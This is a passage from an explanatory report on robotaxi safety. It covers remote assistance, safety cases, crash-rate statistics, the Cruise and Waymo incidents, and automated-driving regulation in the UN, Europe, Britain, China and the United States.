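About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Markey's office found no remote staff overseas at the other six companies. In its report, the office objects that Waymo's overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences, have slower connections and handle data that foreign law may govern. The concern is bipartisan, and Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the transport secretary to investigate.

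Waymo replies that these agents never drive, that it trains them in local road rules and tests them for drugs, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. A company manager told San Francisco's supervisors that the agents' location made no difference during the power cut.

Waymo has the better case on delay. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car is waiting, and the one wrong answer that investigators have described in detail came from an agent in Michigan. Knowledge of the law matters more, since agents answer questions about matters such as school buses, though a test on those questions would show more about what they know than a general licence from either country. The worry about foreign jurisdiction is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how well the agents do their job.

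California legislators considered requiring both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Legal 500 describes the final rule as applying to remote drivers, so Waymo can apparently keep its remote assistants in the Philippines.

### How driverless the cars are

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its vehicles need help. His office argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. Waymo says that the raw number of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them on their own, and that requests per mile have fallen. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles caused about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause about 6 per cent now. The mix of causes has changed, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

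Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on how often remote staff help its vehicles. Together, the vehicles drive about 24,000 miles each hour. If all 70 agents worked continuously and spent 30 seconds on each request, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for about every three miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, but outsiders cannot determine it.

Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. This is a more useful test than whether the car counts as "driverless". Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Its remote agents were helping throughout, so the figure reflects the safety of the car and the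 agents together. However, it covers only part of that safety, because it excludes incidents such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

SB 1246 will provide some of the missing information. Companies must give the state quarterly records of immobilised vehicles, obstructions and technicians' response times, and the state must publish a summary for each manufacturer. The Legal 500's list of those records does not include routine requests for help.

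## Showing that the whole system is safe before and after release

Before a robotaxi and its remote staff start work, someone has to decide whether they are acceptably safe together. No single proof or test can show this, so the company writes a safety case, which the new UN rules will require of manufacturers. The safety case divides one broad claim into narrower ones, supports each with evidence and states the assumptions the evidence depends on.

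### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Suppose a company claims that its car, running version 12 of its software, poses no unreasonable risk on one city's surface streets at up to 45 mph, except in snow. Its safety case might contain these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car can always stop behind a vehicle it has detected | Proof of the following-distance rule | The car reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² or more |
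| The brakes and computer achieve those figures | Track tests on wet and dry surfaces | The test cars are as worn as any in service |
| The car detects people, vehicles and closed lanes in time | Road tests and recorded drives | The recordings resemble this city's streets |
| The car copes with rare conflicts, such as a child running out | Simulation | Simulated people move like real ones |
| The car stops safely when a part fails | Proof of the monitor, and track tests with deliberate faults | Engineers have listed every fault that matters |
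| Remote staff answer correctly and in time | A written procedure, exams and drills | Enough staff are on duty when many cars call at once |

The first sub-claim depends on the second. With these figures, and a car in front that brakes at up to 8 m/s², the following-distance formula requires a gap of 32 metres at 45 mph. If worn tyres on a wet road limit the following car's braking to 4 m/s², the required gap increases to 44 metres.

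Simulation suits situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. A proof can sometimes cover the gaps between simulated cases, as Ghalan and colleagues showed for steering in fog. The remote-staff procedure needs its own evidence, because staff may not answer within a minute even if a rule requires it.

Waymo describes its safety case in similar terms, with "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top claim. The company divides possible hazards among the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the way staff operate the service, and sets acceptance criteria that each new release must meet.

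The main standard for these documents is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers the whole product throughout its life, including maintenance, misuse and the behaviour of other road users. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each relevant item or justify leaving it out. Someone independent of the development team must assess the case, and the company must keep measuring whether its claims hold after release. But UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage, so two cars could both conform while posing quite different risks.

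Ghalan and colleagues also point out that standards of this kind call for engineers to list the ways a system can fail, which is hardest for networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands.

### How an assessor attacks the case

A good assessor assumes that every test result is genuine and looks for ways the top claim could still be false. The evidence may be about something other than the claim. For example, 10,000 simulated crossings in which adults walk at a steady pace provide little evidence of how the system would respond to a child running out from behind a van.

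The developer may also have treated related failures as independent. If the driving software and its monitor each miss a stationary lorry once in 1,000 encounters, and a tenth of those misses come from glare that blinds both, then both will miss it about once in 10,000 encounters instead of the assumed once in a million.

A missing claim is harder to find. The table above doesn't cover what the car does after it hits someone, the situation that led to the robotaxi company Cruise losing its permits in 2023. Assessors can look for such omissions by working backwards from accidents, including those at other companies. They should also ask what test result would have stopped the release, and whether the team decided this before seeing the data.

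### Why driving alone is slow evidence

A seemingly simpler way to show that the cars are safe is to drive them and count deaths. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. Driving 3/*r* miles without a death therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the fleet's rate is below *r*.

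There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so showing that a system matches that rate takes 250 million miles without a death. With one death, it takes about 395 million miles, and with two, 525 million.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the difference, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of success. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 500 years to cover that distance. So many miles are needed because chance can easily hide a small difference. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, and the better fleet about 96, but a count that averages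 96 commonly varies by 10 in either direction.

Waymo's cars together drive the 24,000 miles every hour mentioned in the previous section, or about 210 million miles a year. At that rate, the fleet would need more than 50 years to cover that distance. It would need far less time if its cars were much safer than human drivers. By a similar calculation, a fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths could show that it is safer than human drivers after about 600 million miles. Motorways require more test driving because fatal crashes are rarer there, and Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion kilometres.

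Even then, the result would describe a mixture of old software versions. A company that changes its software every few weeks can't drive hundreds of millions of miles on each version before releasing it.

### What lesser crashes can stand in for

Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rates. Waymo judged in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. The table applies the 3/*r* rule to four kinds of event. The first rate is the national one for deaths, and the others are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates.

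| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Injury crashes matter in themselves, and they are a reasonable early sign that a car is driving badly. They can predict deaths only if the proportion of injury crashes that kill someone stays roughly the same. By the table's figures, human drivers have about 310 injury crashes for every death. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its death rate would be far below the human rate if one in 310 of those crashes were fatal, but equal to it if one in 56 were.

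That seems unlikely on surface streets, because Waymo's serious crashes have fallen even more than its minor ones. It is more likely on a new type of road. A car that handles city junctions well but sometimes drives at speed through motorway roadworks would crash rarely, but those crashes could be severe.

### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

The largest body of evidence concerns Waymo, and much of it comes from the company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers 11 types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

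The main study from outside the company is *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers read companies' reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on met that standard.

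A third kind of comparison uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes, same areas | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions |
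| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes, same areas | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

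The last figure rests on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance can affect such a small count, but even the highest true average consistent with it, about nine, would be 85 per cent below the human figure. Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

The reductions differ by type of crash. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. Rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent lower, at 88 against 169. Other drivers probably cause most of the remaining rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

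*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types rather than the crash rate, so it could include companies that do not publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. These results agree with Waymo's figures but cannot show whether the other companies' cars crash less often.

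### Objections to the comparisons

Waymo chose the human benchmark, which affects how much safer its cars appear. The company raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are often the busiest. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Even if the human rate in San Francisco were as low as in Los Angeles, Waymo's rate in San Francisco would be 73 per cent lower.

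The outside study's results for individual cities are less favourable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 per cent in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. The company's larger reduction for San Francisco covers only injury crashes, so the two results do not contradict each other.

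Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there may be nobody aboard to hurt. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag and crashes that injured someone both fell by 82 per cent, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the fall in injury crashes.

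The companies also write the accounts that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to judge from those accounts whether a person would have reported each crash. Of 512 crashes whose official forms named a police force, the model classed 240 as too minor to report, and in 237 of those 240 the written account never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts themselves but may have missed crashes for the same reason. Their main result would hold even if they had missed as many Waymo crashes as they found, since Waymo's rate would still be 36 per cent below the human rate.

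Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. Instead, it uses such a driver as a benchmark in simulation. In the insurance study, Waymo also had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern safety features. This partly answers the objection, but the comparison is still with ordinary drivers, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more.

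The most important limits on the results are where and to whom they apply. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little, and its main cities get hardly any snow.

Waymo's record does not show that another company's cars are safe. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo's. The comparison covered about three-quarters of a million miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo, which is enough to compare minor crashes but far too little to compare deaths.

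### Checking the assumptions in service

Crash counts arrive late, so a company should also watch the assumptions in its safety case. The robotaxi's computer can record every hard stop and report any weaker than 5 m/s². It can also count how often the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s², and how often a request to remote staff waits more than a minute. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators. The company should agree in advance on a limit for each one and a response, such as lowering the top speed or closing a route, because a team under pressure may otherwise explain away each bad reading.

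In the United States, companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA. Until a 2025 amendment, these included minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report. Companies do not have to report their mileage, so a growing fleet can seem to be getting more dangerous when it is not. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, although its crash rate per mile is falling.

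The reports are also hard to use. IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicates and sort the rest by hand, and concluded that this process could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Crash reports also leave out cases where a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, although these may be the clearest warning of a serious crash.

### What to prove and test again after an update

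An update does not invalidate a whole safety case, but engineers can't tell which parts survive unless they have recorded what each piece of evidence depends on. For the example robotaxi, they might decide as follows:

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained detection network | Detection rates and any proof about the old network | Tests on recorded drives, network proofs and simulations of the whole car |
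| New software that slows the computer | The reaction time in the distance proof | Measurement of the delay, then the proof and braking tests |
| A different make of tyre | The promised braking | Wet and dry track tests |
| Fewer remote staff per car | Waiting times | A drill in which many cars call at once |
| Permission to use freeways | Nearly everything, including the list of hazards | The full case, with new road tests |

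Once engineers have automated proofs and simulations, repeating them takes little effort, so it makes sense to run them for every release. A change can have effects far from the edited code. Engineers can test for these by turning each past failure into a simulated scenario that every later version must handle.

A company can then release the update to a few cars before the rest. This catches obvious faults but gives weak evidence about injuries. At Waymo's average of about 8 miles per car per hour, 100 cars would have to drive for around six weeks without an injury crash to show that they cause no more injury crashes than human drivers. During those weeks, the in-service measures are likely to reveal a problem sooner than the crash count.

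A software fix needs the same scrutiny as any other update. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations had failed, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its active fleet while the department investigated, and the company agreed.

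On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

After a crash, pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. A designer could easily overlook this condition because pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane. A fleet might drive for years without anyone ending up under a car, but an assessor who worked through the possible situations after a collision might well have found the problem.

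On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test without a driver. It found the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. The agency said Cruise had at first shown officials only the video up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in 2024 that staff had meant to show the whole video but had never told officials about the dragging.

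Halving the fleet in August had reduced the public's exposure but had not addressed any particular fault. By late October the regulator had little basis for choosing a more precise restriction, because it no longer trusted the information it would need. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

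Waymo's trouble with construction zones led to a narrower restriction. The early dates below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, and the account of the autumn incidents comes from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How Waymo's driving changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures |
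| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and fix the cause |
| June | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software | Freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo reduced its cars' exposure to closures around 6 November, but three of the entries came three days later |
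| 11 November | The California DMV found an "imminent hazard" | The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using them elsewhere |

The April incidents were a clear warning, but the first response dealt mainly with planned and announced closures. In May the cars drove between cones that were right in front of them. The recall report gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes a passenger's account that the car sped up during one such incident that month, with police in the distance.

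The June update was meant to improve recognition, give construction zones higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later. The autumn incidents show that the evidence for the fix did not cover enough kinds of closure, though they may have had a different cause. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It was still working on the remedy.

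Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, so they do not appear in its crash statistics, which exclude freeways anyway. Waymo's cars can therefore have a low injury rate on city streets and still be an unacceptable hazard on freeways. The DMV's order accordingly let Waymo continue on surface streets. The agency could make this distinction because the fault was confined to one part of the operating conditions and the company had reported what happened.

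To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Meanwhile, it is testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Closures are a better unit than miles for this evidence. If the cars passed 300 closures without entering one, Waymo could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 100. A fleet that met 50 closures a night could still enter one every other night. Passing 3,000 closures without entering one would lower that limit to one entry every 20 nights. The closures would have to differ in their signs, cones, lighting and layout, because seven cars with the same software passing the same row of cones amount to little more than one test.

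## Getting permission for automated driving on public roads

When the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it limited where the company's cars could drive but left the size of the fleet alone. A law can limit any of five things:

- *Who must watch.* German law lets the user of a Level 3 car look away from the road, but not sleep.
- *Where and how fast the system drives.* One UN regulation confines automated lane keeping to roads without pedestrians or cyclists, at up to 130 km/h.
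- *What performance it must show.* The same regulation uses a formula to define when the car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in.
- *Who answers for it.* In Britain a company will answer for how a self-driving car drives, instead of the person in the driving seat.
- *How many vehicles there are.* American law lets a manufacturer sell no more than 2,500 vehicles a year under certain exemptions from safety standards.

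The rules for selling an automated car are separate from those for using it on public roads. In Europe and Japan, an authority must grant type approval before a manufacturer can sell a model, while American manufacturers certify their own. Traffic law determines whether a driver may look away from the road and whether the car may drive with nobody in it.

| Regime | Who watches | Where and how fast | Driving performance | Who answers | Number of vehicles |
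|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Nobody, but a driver must be ready to take over | Roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, up to 130 km/h | Set distances and formulas | National law decides | No cap |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver | Limits the maker sets | Minimum requirements for assistance | Driver | No cap |
| UN Regulation 185 | Nobody, though some systems need a person ready to take over | Conditions the maker declares | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | National law decides | No cap |
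| Germany, Level 4 | Nobody continuously, but a technical supervisor is on call | Areas the authorities approve | Obeys traffic law and stops safely when it cannot continue | Keeper and insurer pay for damage | No cap |
| Britain, once in force | Nobody while the car drives itself | Places and circumstances in the authorisation | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Authorised company | No cap |
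| China, from July 2027 | Nobody, but a Level 3 user must be ready to take over | Conditions the system is designed for | At least as safe as a competent and attentive driver | Other Chinese laws decide | No cap in the standard |
| US federal law | No rule specific to automated driving | States decide | Ordinary vehicle standards | Maker certifies the vehicle, and state law governs most claims | 2,500 a year under an exemption |
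| California | Test driver at the first stage, nobody aboard later | Conditions in the permit | Test miles and evidence given to the DMV | Manufacturer | The DMV can set a limit |

### Regulation 157: lane keeping without supervision

The UN's vehicle regulations are based on a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's type approvals. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, was the first of them to cover a car that drives without supervision. It took effect in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

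The regulation at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place. The road must also have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The maker has to declare a top speed that the car's sensors can support, because the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed the system operates at. For example, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs almost 150 metres to stop from 130 km/h. If its sensors can reliably detect vehicles only up to 100 metres ahead, its limit is about 105 km/h. Ford's system in the San Antonio crash could not have met this requirement, because it was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

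When another car cuts in, the regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A car that begins braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds needs exactly this much room, because the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres before it brakes and 8.3 metres while it brakes. The requirement applies only if the other car holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

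The regulation also sets following distances. At 60 km/h a car must normally stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front, and a bus or heavy lorry at least 40 metres. With the constants used earlier, the RSS formula gives 24 metres for a car that reacts in half a second and 39 metres for one that takes a full second. The 26.7 metres would be too little for the slower car, but a separate clause requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. Above 60 km/h, national traffic law sets the gap, again in phrases such as "large enough".

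When the driver is needed, the system tells them to take over and turns off any film or game on the car's own screens. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself. Each country's traffic law, not the system's approval, determines whether the driver may watch a film in the first place.

### Regulation 171: assistance that the driver must watch

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. It took effect in September 2024 and identifies these systems as SAE Level 2.

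The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who disengages and stop if the driver doesn't respond. According to the regulation, such monitoring cannot directly detect mental distraction. Manufacturers also must not market these systems under names that national authorities consider misleading.

Its drafters worded requirements at three strengths. "Shall" marks what a system must do in every relevant test, "shall aim to" marks what circumstances may sometimes prevent, and "shall be designed to" marks what an assessor can check more easily in the design than on the road. An engineer could turn a "shall" requirement into a property to be proved. The requirement to obey traffic rules during manoeuvres that the system starts by itself uses "shall be designed to". The drafters accept that full compliance may be impossible across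 many countries and expect the driver's continued involvement to make up for it, but drivers in the BlueCruise crashes did not give the kind of attention this requires.

### Regulation 185 and its companion

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 treaty and leads to type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTR 26 as a non-binding template that each country may turn into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs records that twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the European Union, and three abstained.

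Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. However, the United Nations' formal notice, dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. If only one country objects, the regulation will not apply to that country but will still take effect for the others.

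The regulation covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that it classifies features by whether they need a "fallback user" to take over on request, rather than by SAE level. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

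A maker has four main duties:

1. It runs a *safety management system*, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after sale. Independent auditors check it. For the robotaxi in the previous section, such a procedure would ensure that a new make of tyre led to new braking tests.
2. It submits a *safety case* arguing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority can audit the evidence, judge whether the simulations are credible and order more tests.
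3. It *monitors and reports*. After release, the maker must look for safety problems, investigate them, tell the authorities and correct the safety case.
4. It fits a *data recorder*, so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

The driving requirements are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and notes that it sets no numerical performance thresholds. This requirement resembles the aim of RSS, but has no formula for deciding who caused a collision. Guidance that SAE International proposed in May (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would make it more concrete. If a car had a collision during approval testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and show that it had dealt with any contribution from its system.

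The drafters are already working on the gaps. They left remote assistance for a later version, although every robotaxi company that answered Senator Markey uses it. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would have been useful in the San Francisco power cut. Britain reported that the definition of a "critical occurrence", which affects what manufacturers must report, is logically inconsistent.

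The Commission also wants makers to report warning signs as well as crashes. It tested possible measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead worked best. If one crash were compared with one stretch of normal driving on this measure, the crash would score as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to spot trends in a fleet, but not to judge a single event.

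Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed that the text state explicitly that the system must abandon a handover and bring the car to a safe state if the person is not properly engaged when the time runs out. They would also require an appropriate response from the person, which is a better test than a glance at the road, as the Ford monitor's 0.2-second threshold showed.

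According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, so the first applicants may have to work from drafts. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that at least two rounds of amendments should follow. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

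### How good is a competent and careful driver?

Regulation 185 requires a system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 used the same phrase and quantified it with two model drivers. One perceives a risk in 0.4 seconds, starts braking 0.75 seconds later, and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². Simulations of this driver help determine which collisions count as preventable.

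The model driver in Regulation 157, travelling at 50 km/h towards an obstacle, stops in about 33 metres. If the driver took 2.5 seconds to start braking, the distance would be 51 metres. An automated car that needs 40 metres would therefore be worse than the first careful driver but better than the slower one. The model is demanding because it represents an attentive driver who also has assistance systems.

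According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance for Regulation 185 would have makers explain how they understand the standard. They might compare their system with a reference driver, with data on a population of drivers or with a description of good driving behaviour. No method is presumed better than another. This leaves room for better methods, but it also lets a maker choose the comparison that favours its car. An authority can reduce this risk by requiring the maker to choose a comparison before seeing the results.

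Britain had a similar debate when the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales were preparing the country's law. They considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low. The average-driver standard is the easiest to measure, but bad drivers lower the average. The no-fault standard is the closest to RSS and has the same weakness, since a car can still crash without being at fault.

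### Germany, Britain and China

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles to drive without anyone at the wheel since 2021, and added detailed procedures in 2022. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and another authority, usually at state level, approves the area where it will operate. The vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can switch off automated driving and authorise manoeuvres.

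If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough information to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre but does not steer, and the vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. This is the remote assistance described earlier, with the supervisor's duties set by statute. It has the same weakness seen in the Austin school bus incident.

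Crash victims can claim from the vehicle's keeper, who must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. They do not first have to show whether the software or the supervisor was at fault.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the vehicle drives. This is usually the carmaker or software developer. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or careless driving. That person must still respond to a request to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car needs nobody in that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

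Most of this system is not yet in operation. As of July 2026, ministers had yet to make the secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The government said in 2025 that it was aiming for the second half of 2027. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform the technical approval and the Act's own authorisation to be required as well, so UN type approval alone would not be enough to put a self-driving car on a British road.

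China has made more of the UN text binding than the 1998 treaty requires. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its delegate told the UN working party in January that the national standard was based on the draft global technical regulation but had additional and more detailed provisions. Until the standard takes effect, China is using individual approvals with tight limits. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

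### The United States: certify first, answer later

No American authority approves a car before sale. The maker certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards include requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but no test of whether software can drive.

An automated car with ordinary controls needs no special federal permission. Waymo's almost 4,500 cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the existing standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle without them and needed an exemption, which it received in July 2026. Such exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year. This limit restricts unusual vehicle designs rather than automated driving, so it would not apply to a car with worse software but ordinary controls.

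In September 2026 the federal government published a strategy on automated vehicles, and it is planning performance tests. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases, roadworks, emergency crews and remote assistance. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027, so the guidance will not be final for some time.

The vote for GTR 26 does not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and to give its reasons in writing if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence what regulators accept as good evidence.

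Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in Congress in February 2026. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### California's permits and notices

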